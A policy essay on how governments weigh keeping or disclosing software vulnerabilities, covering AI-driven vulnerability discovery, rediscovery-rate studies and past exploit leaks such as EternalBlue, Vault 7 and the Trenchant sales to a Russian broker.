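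The intelligence case for keeping the flaw is that the laboratory would be a high-priority target, and its staff's messages might show what the suspected run is for. But the charter also requires the board to consider alternatives, and the NSA might get into the same accounts with a stolen password. The flaw's value also depends on the staff discussing forbidden work in an American company's chat program, which a careful government would not allow.

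The other two considerations also favour disclosure. If it became public that the NSA had known about the flaw, the maker would have good reason to distrust the government and might lose some foreign customers. Allied ministries would learn that Washington had left their messages exposed.

A board that took the charter's preference for disclosure seriously would probably tell the maker about the flaw. The NSA's best reply is that a secret project to build superintelligence could endanger everyone, so the interest in watching it is overriding. The charter gives no method for comparing a small chance of catastrophe with a near-certain but ordinary risk to millions of users. If members accept the NSA's argument for one flaw, they will find it hard to reject for the next, because almost any flaw looks worth keeping when the danger is large enough.

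Board members might compromise by keeping the flaw secret until the suspected run is over. If the laboratory starts a 100-day run in January, it will finish in April, but the board's next yearly review would not be due until the following January. Users would stay exposed for almost nine months after the reason for keeping the flaw had ended, unless members had set an earlier review date.

The result would probably be different for a Chinese chat program, such as the one ByteDance makes. Few American companies rely on it, so there is much less defensive reason to disclose a flaw in it. A Chinese laboratory is also more likely to use it. The charter's criteria therefore leave the government considerable room to keep flaws in Chinese software and use them to monitor Chinese developers. The choice is harder for phones, browsers and server software, because people in both countries use the same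 products.

Other government officials approve the operations that use these flaws, so unless the board attaches conditions, an agency that kept a flaw for spying could later get permission to use it for sabotage.

### When an AI company finds the flaw

The charter assumes that the government will usually know about a flaw before the product's maker does, and can therefore choose whether to keep it secret. AI companies now find serious weaknesses themselves. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, it and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported these "promptly" to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

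On 2 December, the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers.

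Neither the government nor the companies named the affected standards. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’* that this omission led to increasingly dire speculation online, including that major parts of the internet would be vulnerable within days or weeks.

The charter's wording seems to cover these weaknesses, because it includes flaws the government learns of as well as those it finds. There is no public sign of whether the review board considered them. The process is also poorly suited to mathematical weaknesses. The maker of a product can patch an ordinary flaw, but fixing a mathematical one requires many organisations to replace their encryption, which can take years. That is a good reason to delay publishing details, since attackers could use them long before most systems had changed. Meanwhile,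 intelligence agencies that know about the weaknesses may also be able to exploit them. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a government was keeping quiet to protect the public or to preserve an advantage.

Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. The public record does not show whether it did. He also argues that the VEP is biased, and thinks that NIST, the civilian standards agency, should speak for the government on such matters and that officials should brief independent cryptographers and let them talk.

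Anthropic had been more open about an earlier discovery. Days before the government's announcement, it published research that lowered confidence in a family of post-quantum methods, after first showing the results to outside cryptographers and the government. Experts could check the work and judge how serious the finding was.

In practice, the companies and the government seem to have decided together what the public would learn in December. The companies had more bargaining power than a government employee who finds a flaw, because they could have published without permission, but they also have reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. They reported to the government and consulted it before going public, which somewhat resembles what China requires by law. However, American companies have no general duty to report flaws, and the government itself announced that the discoveries existed.

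The NSA also wants access to the models that make these discoveries. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the agency's key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models. *America's Next Top (Cyber) Model* (Uren, 2026) argues that the NSA and Cyber Command need models from every American AI company, because nobody knows which will be best at finding flaws. Any zero-day the agency found with such a model would fall under the VEP like any other, unless an exemption applied.

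AI could give governments far more vulnerabilities to review. If it raised new submissions from 32 a year to 3,200, a board that still disclosed 90% would keep 320 a year instead of three, and its members would have to judge more than a dozen submissions every working day. Healey and Daniel conclude that the process must change to handle the coming increase.

A separate government programme, Gold Eagle, is meant to help companies and infrastructure operators coordinate the disclosure and repair of flaws that AI discovers, according to *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a client briefing from the law firm Wiley. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises about it were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to patch first. If companies report the flaws they find directly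 to the makers of the affected products, intelligence agencies will have fewer chances to keep those flaws secret.

The government may instead restrict the research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the companies halt their AI cryptography research and has proposed rules for future work. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that such limits could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The companies make a similar case. They have an obvious interest in avoiding restrictions, but they are right that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. Restrictions on American companies would not stop Chinese companies from looking for weaknesses. If the NSA kept its own access to the models, the restrictions would also mean that more of the weaknesses Americans found started out as government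 secrets.

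## How likely is it that someone else finds and uses the same flaw?

When Rob Joyce argued for keeping some flaws secret, he assumed that American agencies and their adversaries rarely find the same ones. A rediscovery occurs when someone independently finds a vulnerability that another party already holds in secret. Two 2017 studies tried to measure how often this happens. People did most of the searching then, with some help from automatic testing tools, so the results are a historical baseline rather than a forecast for 2026.

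### A private stock of 207 exploits

Ablon and Bogart obtained the records of a private research group that had developed 207 exploits between 2002 and 2016. They code-named the group BUSBY and thought its collection was fairly similar to what a sophisticated state might hold. For each exploit, they checked whether the underlying flaw had since become public.

The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw, but a quarter lasted no more than about 18 months and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The average comes from the 127 exploits with usable dates. About half of those were still alive when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart used a statistical model to estimate how much longer those exploits would last.

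To measure rediscovery, the researchers examined the collection year by year, removing exploits that had died. In the median year, other people had found and published 5.76% of the flaws. This share varied widely between years, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points. The length of the period mattered even more, as the share was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

RAND's well-known figure of 5.7% a year is a low reading of its own data, and it is hard to reconcile with the average exploit life of 6.9 years. If exploits die at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, about 13.5% should die each year. A rate of 5.7% would imply an average life of about 17 years. Part of the gap probably comes from the samples. The yearly figure seems to count exploits whose fate was unknown or whose flaw disappeared when programmers rewrote the code, while the calculation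 of average life leaves them out. The yearly figure is also a median, so it doesn't reflect how high the rate was in the worst years.

Nine of the exploits used flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders. Seven of those became public, after 1.4 years on average. The sample is tiny, but it suggests a weakness in the American review process, which exempts many purchased flaws. Those may be the flaws that other people find soonest.

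Ablon and Bogart also tested whether features such as the type of flaw or the operating system predicted a long life, and found no statistically significant predictors. They could have missed a real difference because there were so few deaths in each category. For now, a review board has little basis for saying that one kind of flaw is safer to keep than another.

### Duplicate reports to software makers

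In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public software instead of a secret collection. They searched the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and OpenSSL, an encryption library, for serious flaws that two separate parties had reported before a patch came out. Of 2,679 flaws, 340 (12.7%) had at least one duplicate report. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL's rate of 3.5% means little because it is based on two duplicates among 57 flaws.

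These are the revised figures, from October 2017. The first version, published that July, put the rate for the whole dataset as high as 19.6% in 2016. Within weeks, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes. Some of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same flaw repeatedly, or from one person reporting it twice.

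In the July version, Herr and colleagues also combined their rediscovery rates with an estimate of how many flaws the NSA held. They suggested that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government was keeping secret and others had rediscovered. They dropped this from the revision because no public research shows how the flaws that governments hold differ from others. That leaves no usable estimate of how often a rediscovered flaw is used in an attack.

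The revised rates could be too low. People have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, so the study covers each flaw only for the weeks or months before its patch. The records were also incomplete. Two teams found the Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. The rates could also be too high, because bug hunters follow each other's work and some of the duplicates may not have been independent.

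Within three months of the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws, compared with RAND's 0.87%. Most of this gap arises because the teams counted different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public finds flaws that private specialists have chosen for use in attacks. These specialists often search by hand in places that automatic tools cover poorly. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties report the same serious flaw, including flaws that are easy to find or useless to a spy.

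An intelligence agency's stock of flaws probably looks more like BUSBY's. If so, the low rediscovery rates favour keeping flaws secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, a review board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose them.

However, neither study could count how often a rival agency finds the same flaw and quietly uses it, which is the case that matters most to a government. Ablon and Bogart thought the overlap between two secret collections might be higher than their figure because the collectors use similar techniques, or lower because each collector tends to stop after finding a few flaws in a given product.

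### From one flaw to a stockpile

Suppose an agency holds *n* exploits for *t* years, and each has a chance *r* of rediscovery in any year. The chance that someone rediscovers at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*nt*</sup>

The term 1 − *r* is the chance that no one else finds the flaw behind a given exploit in one year. Raising it to the number of exploits times the number of years gives the chance that no one else finds any of the flaws, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that someone finds at least one. At RAND's rate, the chance over three years is 1 − 0.943<sup>3</sup>, or 16%, for one exploit and 1 − 0.943<sup>30</sup>, or 83%, for ten.

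| Yearly rate | Where it comes from | One exploit, three years | At least one of ten, three years | Average number found out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon and Bogart, median year | 16% | 83% | 1.6 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, all products | 33% | 98% | 3.3 |
| 13.5% | Implied by RAND's average life | 35% | 99% | 3.5 |
| 21.9% | Herr and colleagues, Android | 52% | over 99% | 5.2 |

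An official deciding about a single flaw might reasonably accept a 16% risk that someone else will find it within three years. A government that accepts that risk for ten flaws should expect others to find one or two of them in that time. The American board decides on each flaw separately, so it can easily approve a stockpile whose total risk none of its members would have accepted.

The formula assumes that rediscoveries are independent, which is often untrue. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when someone publishes a flaw in a piece of code, many others search the same code for more. If all ten flaws were in one component and were always rediscovered together, the chance of losing any would be only 16%, but the agency would then lose all ten. The average number of losses would still be 1.6.

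It also assumes a constant rate, which roughly fits RAND's data. The survival figures imply that about 17% of exploits died per year in the first 18 months, 11% per year until about the fifth year, and 14% per year after that. A sudden improvement in methods for finding flaws would break the assumption for every exploit in the stock at once.

The formula also doesn't distinguish between the people who might find the flaw. If the software's maker finds and fixes it, the agency loses an exploit and the public is safer. The public is in more danger if a criminal or a foreign agency finds it, even though the agency's exploit still works.

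### What AI has found

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is good at finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, says the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several partners said they were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of Firefox. For comparison, Herr and colleagues counted 1,119 Firefox vulnerabilities of all severities from 2012 to 2016.

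Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these by May. About 91% were real, and 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

Repairs came much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic noted that most of the reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to fixing them.

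Outsiders have questioned the numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked the company's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. Anthropic had reported 26,153 findings by then, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among flaws rated by both the model and the maintainers, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity, who works for the security firm VulnCheck, still considers such models very useful for finding flaws.

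Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained about the lack of published detail and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right about Mythos, more people can run the same search, so anyone who stockpiles flaws faces a greater risk that others will find them.

These counts show that AI finds many flaws, but are much weaker evidence of how often it finds a flaw that somebody else already holds. Garrity found two entries marked as duplicates and 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Together these make up less than 1% of the ledger, but a larger share of the entries whose details Anthropic has revealed.

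An intelligence agency needs to know how many of its own secret flaws a model would find, which even a complete count would not show. The agency could test this by having a model search the affected software. If the model found a flaw in an afternoon, the agency would have little reason to think that nobody else would find it.

### Do stockpiles decay faster?

If AI has made rediscovery ten times as likely at any given moment, in line with the speed-up that Anthropic's partners reported for finding bugs, RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year would rise to 44%. A single exploit held for three years would then have an 83% chance of being rediscovered. At RAND's original rate, that is the chance that at least one of ten exploits would be rediscovered over the same period.

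If others find ten times as many flaws, an agency is harmed only if the flaws it uses are among them. The likelihood of that depends heavily on how many flaws the software contains. If Firefox had 1,000 vulnerabilities before Mozilla fixed 271, and Mozilla was equally likely to find any of them, an agency would have lost about a quarter of the Firefox flaws it was keeping secret. If Firefox had 10,000, the agency would have lost less than 3%.

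Long before Mythos, experts disagreed about how plentiful software flaws are. Ablon and Bogart cite Schneier's view that they are plentiful, and the security researcher Dan Geer's view that they are scarce enough for the US government to corner the market. The results from Firefox, which experts had been inspecting for two decades, suggest that Schneier was closer to the truth. But the flaws that a model finds in bulk may be easier to find than those an intelligence agency selects.

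A flaw also stays useful until somebody fixes it and users install the patch. Even by Anthropic's higher count, maintainers had fixed less than 2% of the findings after nearly five months. An exploit for one of the other flaws would still work, though the agency holding it would no longer be alone in knowing about the flaw. In much open-source software, AI is probably uncovering flaws faster than people are patching them.

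Companies that can patch their own products fix flaws faster. These include the makers of the phones, browsers and chat services that an AI developer's staff use, so an agency that relies on flaws in those products will probably lose its exploits sooner than RAND's figures suggest. But a flaw in an old power controller that nobody updates may stay usable no matter how many others find it.

### Are replacements cheaper?

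An agency that loses exploits faster can also use AI to replace them faster. People in the business told Ablon and Bogart that finding a suitable flaw usually took longer than building the exploit. AI helps with both. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use, and built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The flaw now has a patch.

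The case for a large stockpile is weaker if an agency can replace lost exploits quickly. At the 44% rate, an agency that could not replace them would need four to be 95% sure that at least one still worked after a year. If it could replace a lost exploit within a month, two would be enough, because the chance of losing both in the same month is about 0.2%. Telling the maker about a flaw would then set the agency back by perhaps a month's work, rather than the years of access it might once have lost.

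Supporters of retention can argue that if flaws are so plentiful, disclosing one hardly protects anybody, a point Ablon and Bogart also raise. This objection was stronger when an expert needed weeks to find each flaw. Today, a maker who learns of one flaw can have a model search the rest of the product for similar ones, so a single disclosure may lead to many repairs.

Both sides can use AI to find flaws. Anthropic expects many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, which describes AI tools for finding flaws emerging in both the United States and China. A replacement exploit may therefore last no longer than the one it replaces. The agency also has to adapt it to the target's systems, and each new break-in gives the target another chance to notice.

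Both readings seem right for software whose makers patch it quickly. Together they support holding fewer flaws for less time, but not giving up hacking, because a government that can find a new flaw when it needs one has less need to keep any in reserve.

### What Gold Eagle could measure

The US government may soon have much better data on rediscovery. The White House (2026) announced in July that Gold Eagle, its clearinghouse for software flaws, had begun to collect and rank reports from many industries, but it gave no numbers. In August, the government added a tool designed to spot duplicate reports, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Herr and colleagues had to piece together duplicates from the records of four products, whereas Gold Eagle could publish a rediscovery rate for hundreds of products and update it as AI models improve.

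A clearinghouse with a central list of serious, unfixed flaws would be an excellent target for a foreign agency. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the government had not explained at launch how it would protect sensitive data.

The executive order behind Gold Eagle makes the director of the NSA a member of the clearinghouse, according to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* (2026). This could help the government decide which flaws to keep secret, because the NSA could see when someone else reports a flaw it holds and reconsider. But the same reports could also supply the agency with flaws it did not know about.

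### "Nobody but us"

American intelligence officials call a flaw "nobody but us", or NOBUS, if they believe only their own side can exploit it. If they are right, keeping the flaw secret endangers only the target. Ablon and Bogart describe a strict version of this idea, under which a government should stockpile a flaw "only if one is confident that no one else will find the zero-day". They present this as one position in the debate, without recommending it.

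Officials may be confident that no one else will use the same flaw because they think finding it takes rare skill, or because they think using it takes something their rivals lack, such as enormous computing power, a secret key or a tap on a particular cable.

AI undermines the claim about skill. Herr and colleagues mention a common belief that the NSA relies heavily on mathematics to find flaws, and so would know of an unusual number of weaknesses in cryptography. But Anthropic and OpenAI have now each found such weaknesses, in a field where government mathematicians were thought to be far ahead. The companies did not say whether they had found the same ones.

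A flaw that requires a secret key to exploit is safer, because other people can know all about it and still be unable to use it unless someone steals the key. But such flaws are of limited use for watching AI developers, because an agency would more likely get into their phones and chat accounts through ordinary programming mistakes that anyone might find.

An agency can't check a NOBUS ("nobody but us") claim against rivals' stockpiles, the evidence it most needs, because rivals don't publish them. If a flaw has stayed out of public view for five years, it may be hard to find, or a foreign service may have been using it secretly for most of that time.

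### Software that both sides run

The damage from a wrong guess depends on who else uses the software. AI developers in the United States and China buy different chat programs but share much of their underlying software. Both run Linux on their servers and train models with open-source tools such as PyTorch, and their employees carry phones that run Android or Apple's iOS. An agency that keeps a flaw in any of these secret exposes its own country's laboratories to whoever finds it next.

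A government that keeps a flaw secret leaves almost nobody else exposed if the flaw exists only in the target's own systems, such as a program the laboratory wrote to assign jobs to chips or a server that one of its engineers set up wrongly. No American hospital or company depends on these systems, so if someone else found the flaw, the agency would lose its access but the public would not be harmed.

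In-house scheduling software would be an especially attractive target because it keeps job records. But an agency usually can't study a program that exists only inside the target's network until it has broken in some other way, which may depend on a flaw in a shared product. Many data centres also schedule jobs with open-source programs such as Slurm, which supercomputers around the world use. Even software that looks unique often contains shared parts, and a laboratory's private tool may rely on the same encryption library as a bank's website.

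A review board should ask which component contains the flaw, as well as who makes the product. The board can reasonably consider keeping a flaw secret if the target's own engineers wrote the faulty code. But if the flaw is in a library they copied from a public site, it also affects other software that uses the library.

### The exposure of a state's own laboratories

American AI developers have a lot to lose from a shared flaw. In a 2024 study of how to protect model weights, which introduced the five-level security scale, RAND judged that withstanding the most capable states would take considerably more investment over several years. The same year, Gladstone AI, which the US State Department had commissioned to study the risks of advanced AI, reported that staff at leading laboratories privately considered their employers' security inadequate against a sophisticated thief. The December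 2026 press report that put Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level 3 suggests that the problem remains.

Suppose the NSA keeps an iPhone flaw for three years to watch one Chinese laboratory. A Chinese agency that finds the same flaw can use it against every American laboratory whose staff carry iPhones. Keeping the flaw is worthwhile only if the expected gain is greater than the loss from Chinese use multiplied by the chance of a Chinese rediscovery. If that chance were 16%, the loss would have to be less than about six times the gain. At 83%, it would have to be less than about 1.2 times the gain.

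Both percentages describe the chance that the flaw becomes public, which is only a rough proxy for the chance that China finds it. Often the software's maker finds a flaw, and then China gains nothing. But a Chinese agency that finds one will not announce it, so the public record misses the cases that would hurt the United States.

The loss should also include only what China could not have obtained another way. A spy who can trick an employee into giving up a password does not need the iPhone flaw, so fixing it would protect the laboratory only a little. This is a fair argument for keeping the flaw secret while the laboratories' other defences are weak, but each remaining software flaw matters more as those defences improve.

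The United States would probably lose more than it gained by keeping such a flaw secret. Arnold thinks American laboratories are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, and the country with more advanced models and weaker security has the most reason to get shared software fixed. The opposite may be true for China, so its agencies could rationally keep a flaw secret that American agencies ought to disclose.

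The NSA could keep the flaw for its own use while quietly telling American laboratories how to protect themselves. Ablon and Bogart report that some people favour a similar approach for the public, with the government distributing protective settings without explaining what they protect against. They also found that experienced exploit developers can often locate a flaw from just a hint about which piece of code contains it. A warning to a dozen companies would be a considerable hint, and foreign spies may already have penetrated some of those companies.

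## What happened when governments lost control of their exploits?

A rival doesn't have to rediscover a flaw if it can steal the exploit or buy it from a thief. Theft is worse for the public than rediscovery because a thief gets a tool that already works, and may get dozens at once, while someone who finds a flaw independently still has to build one. The public has learned of at least three such American losses since 2016: at the NSA, the CIA, and a contractor that develops exploits for the United States and its allies.

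### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA's best-known loss is EternalBlue, a tool that broke into Windows computers through their network file-sharing feature. Schneier's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* cites a Washington Post report that the agency used EternalBlue "for more than five years" and worried that others might use it too. Schneier adds that many American national security and infrastructure systems ran the vulnerable software.

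In January 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced an auction of dozens of NSA tools. Nobody has publicly established who the group was or how it got the tools. Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* lists signs that the NSA then warned Microsoft. In February, Microsoft cancelled its monthly release of patches for the first time. It fixed the flaws on 14 March without saying who had reported them, and later declined to confirm or deny that the NSA was its source. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

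On 12 May, attackers used the exploit to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), which examines the effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The NHS was not a specific target, but the attack disrupted at least 80 of its 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked 34 of the disrupted trusts out of devices, and many of the others shut down email and other systems as a precaution. It also infected 595 family doctors' practices.

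NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,500. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had urgent referrals cancelled. Five hospitals sent emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, and none paid the ransom. The auditors could not give a financial cost because the Department of Health did not know it. The damage would have been greater if a security researcher had not found a way that same evening to stop the program from locking more devices.

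### Would an earlier fix have protected the hospitals?

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft had released the patch 59 days before the attack. The NHS's technology agency had twice told trusts to install it, but nobody checked whether they had. A minority of the infected devices ran Windows XP, an older version that no longer received patches. XP was also built into some medical equipment, such as MRI scanners, which hospital staff could not update themselves.

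*NHS cyber attack*, published by the data protection regulator (ICO), quotes Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, as saying that the NHS could have prevented the attack by "following basic IT security best practice". That is a fair criticism of the hospitals, but it does not show that the NSA's secrecy was harmless.

If the agency had told Microsoft about the flaws five years before the attack, most of the computers that hospitals bought or rebuilt in those years would have come with the fix. Any machine updated even once since then would also have had it. Windows XP would probably have received a patch, because Microsoft supported it until 2014. An earlier fix would have helped slow updaters most, since those who update promptly were already safe by May.

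Early disclosure would not have ruled out a similar attack, because criminals could have worked out the flaws from the patch. But they would have had to build the exploit themselves instead of using the NSA's. By disclosing early, the agency would also have given up whatever intelligence it collected with EternalBlue over five years, and outsiders can't judge how valuable that was.

If the NSA did warn Microsoft, the warning probably prevented a lot of damage, because the infected NHS organisations all had unpatched or unsupported systems. But the Shadow Brokers had advertised what they had. The NSA would have had much less reason to warn Microsoft about exploits stolen by someone who kept quiet.

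### The CIA's Vault 7

In spring 2016, a CIA employee copied a large part of the network on which the agency's Center for Cyber Intelligence developed its hacking tools. The CIA learned of the theft only in March 2017, when WikiLeaks began to publish the material under the name Vault 7. According to TechTarget, the release included nearly 9,000 documents and files, with previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Windows, iOS and Android. Salon's *The CIA's cyber intelligence unit had terrible cybersecurity, inquiry finds* (2020) mentions a method for breaking into Cisco's network switches. In 2022, a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft.

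The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls everyday security in the agency's hacking unit "woefully lax". Staff shared administrators' passwords. The agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and it did not limit which employees had access to most of its sensitive tools. Its records of network activity were so poor that it could only estimate the loss at between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The network still met all the agency's requirements at the time.

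The reviewers also criticised the unit for failing to prepare in case its tools were exposed. But they believed, with moderate confidence, that WikiLeaks did not have the finished versions of the tools, which the unit had kept in a better-protected folder. These findings are public because prosecutors used part of the review as evidence in court, and Senator Ron Wyden's office then obtained it from the Justice Department.

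Most of the known harm from the Vault 7 leak fell on the CIA. IOL reports that the leak made the agency shut down some intelligence operations and alerted foreign adversaries to its techniques. Nobody has publicly traced an attack on the scale of WannaCry to Vault 7. One likely reason is that WikiLeaks published mainly manuals and limited source code, whereas the Shadow Brokers released working tools.

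Earlier disclosure of the flaws would have protected people who used the affected products, but not the CIA's operations, because the manuals would still have revealed how its hackers worked. A programme for watching AI developers would face the same danger. After such a leak, every laboratory could check the manuals against its network records to find out whether someone had been watching it, and the agency could lose sight of all its targets in the same week.

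### Eight tools for a Russian broker

The third loss happened at a company, Trenchant, which develops exploits and is a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years its general manager, an Australian named Peter Williams, stole eight exploit components meant for sale only to the US government and selected allies. He sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency, under written contracts that also provided for later payments for technical support. A judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison on 24 February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

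The judge ordered Williams to forfeit $1.3 million, the amount prosecutors said he had earned, according to CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits*. Jeanine Pirro, the US attorney in Washington, said he had sold the tools for "up to $4 million", which may include payments that the contracts promised but the broker never made. Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, or more than $4 million per component, compared with the roughly $160,000 he earned for each.

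Trenchant's own precautions failed because Williams was in charge of them. He had earlier worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, so he had presumably passed strict background checks. When Trenchant suspected a leak, Williams led the investigation and dismissed a researcher who later said he had been made a scapegoat (Uren, 2025, *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*). Prosecutors have not accused the company of wrongdoing.

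The Justice Department did not name the broker, but the US Treasury identified it as Operation Zero when it imposed sanctions on the firm the same day. MeriTalk quotes the Treasury as saying that Operation Zero sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom the government has not named. The judge noted that Williams acknowledged harming the intelligence communities of the United States and Australia. Pirro claimed that the tools would have let Russia get into millions of devices, but no victims of attacks with the eight components have been publicly identified.

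Officials have not named the affected products, so it is hard to say whether earlier disclosure would have helped. The American review process might never have considered these flaws, because a contractor can hold an exploit for months before an agency buys it and the charter exempts many purchases. It might have been more useful to warn the software makers quickly once Trenchant suspected a leak. The government has not said whether anyone warned them.

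Uren does not think the case is a reason to stop buying exploits from companies. The NSA is reluctant to share its tools with the FBI, which may have to explain its methods in court, and many smaller agencies can't develop their own. He expects governments to tighten the vetting of contractors' staff instead, and he accepts that "perfect security is impossible." But buying exploits also increases the number of places they can be stolen from. If an agency, its supplier and two allies all hold the same tool, it is only as secure as the least secure of the four.

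### An iPhone kit with three sets of users

In February 2025, Google's threat analysts captured parts of an unfamiliar set of iPhone exploits, which its developers seem to have called Coruna. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces its use through that year. Google first saw a surveillance vendor's customer use it against carefully chosen targets. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had hidden it on many Ukrainian websites to attack selected visitors. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China had put it on a large number of fake financial websites to attack iPhone users in any location. Their software looked for cryptocurrency wallets and for notes containing phrases such as "bank account".

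Google recovered the whole kit from these websites. In one case the criminals used a test version, which left the exploits and their code names readable. The kit had 23 exploits, which together could take over iPhones running software released from September 2019 to December 2023. The phone security company iVerify estimates that the attack affected at least 42,000 devices, according to CyberScoop's *Possible U.S.-developed exploits linked to first known ‘mass’ iOS attack* (2026).

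The order in which these groups used the kit is fairly well established, but its origin and its route between them are not. Google calls the route "unclear", though it suspects a market in second-hand exploits, and it does not identify the developer. iVerify says it has some evidence that Coruna is "a leaked U.S. government framework". Its co-founder Rocky Cole pointed to the high quality of the code and to comments by native English speakers, which reminded him of jokes among American defence contractors. His experience in that industry gives his opinion some weight, but skilled programmers in Britain, Canada or Australia could also have written such code and comments.

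Another clue is that two of the exploits use the same flaws as Operation Triangulation, a hacking campaign that the Russian security firm Kaspersky revealed in 2023. Russia's government blamed the United States for the campaign, and the NSA declined to comment. The shared flaws don't prove that the same developers wrote both sets of exploits, because Apple patched the two flaws in 2023 and other skilled developers could then have studied the patches and written their own exploits.

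Some former employees and outside researchers have linked Coruna to Trenchant. The dates are compatible, because Williams stole from the company between 2022 and 2025 and the newest phone software the kit attacks dates from late 2023. But neither Google nor the Justice Department has made that link, and nobody has published a list of what Williams sold.

A government can also lose an exploit by using it. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, argues that whenever the NSA used EternalBlue, the target might have recorded the network traffic and learned how the exploit worked. The target could then have attached its own software and used the exploit against others. Many targets would not notice, but an AI laboratory has unusually capable engineers and good reason to record its network traffic. If it caught an iPhone exploit, it could pass the exploit to its own government, whose spies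 could use it on American laboratories until Apple fixed the flaw.

Whoever built Coruna, its victims in 2025 could have avoided it by installing fixes that were at least a year old. By January 2024, Apple had fixed all five browser flaws that the kit used to get in, over a year before Google first saw the kit. The flaws had started as zero-days but no longer were when these victims were attacked, although the security researcher Patrick Wardle remarked that "even lowly cybercriminals" were using zero-days against Apple's customers. An earlier fix would still have helped some victims. If Apple had known about the newest of the five flaws before it released iOS 17, for example, anyone who installed that version and never updated again would have been safe from that flaw.

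### DarkSword

The second iPhone exploit, DarkSword, spread before the fixes were ready. It combined six flaws, three of which attackers used as zero-days. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a first group using it in early November 2025 to attack people in Saudi Arabia through a website imitating Snapchat. Later that month, DarkSword was used in Turkey, in activity linked to the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense, and in January 2026 another customer of that vendor used it in Malaysia. By December, the suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was aiming DarkSword at Ukrainians.

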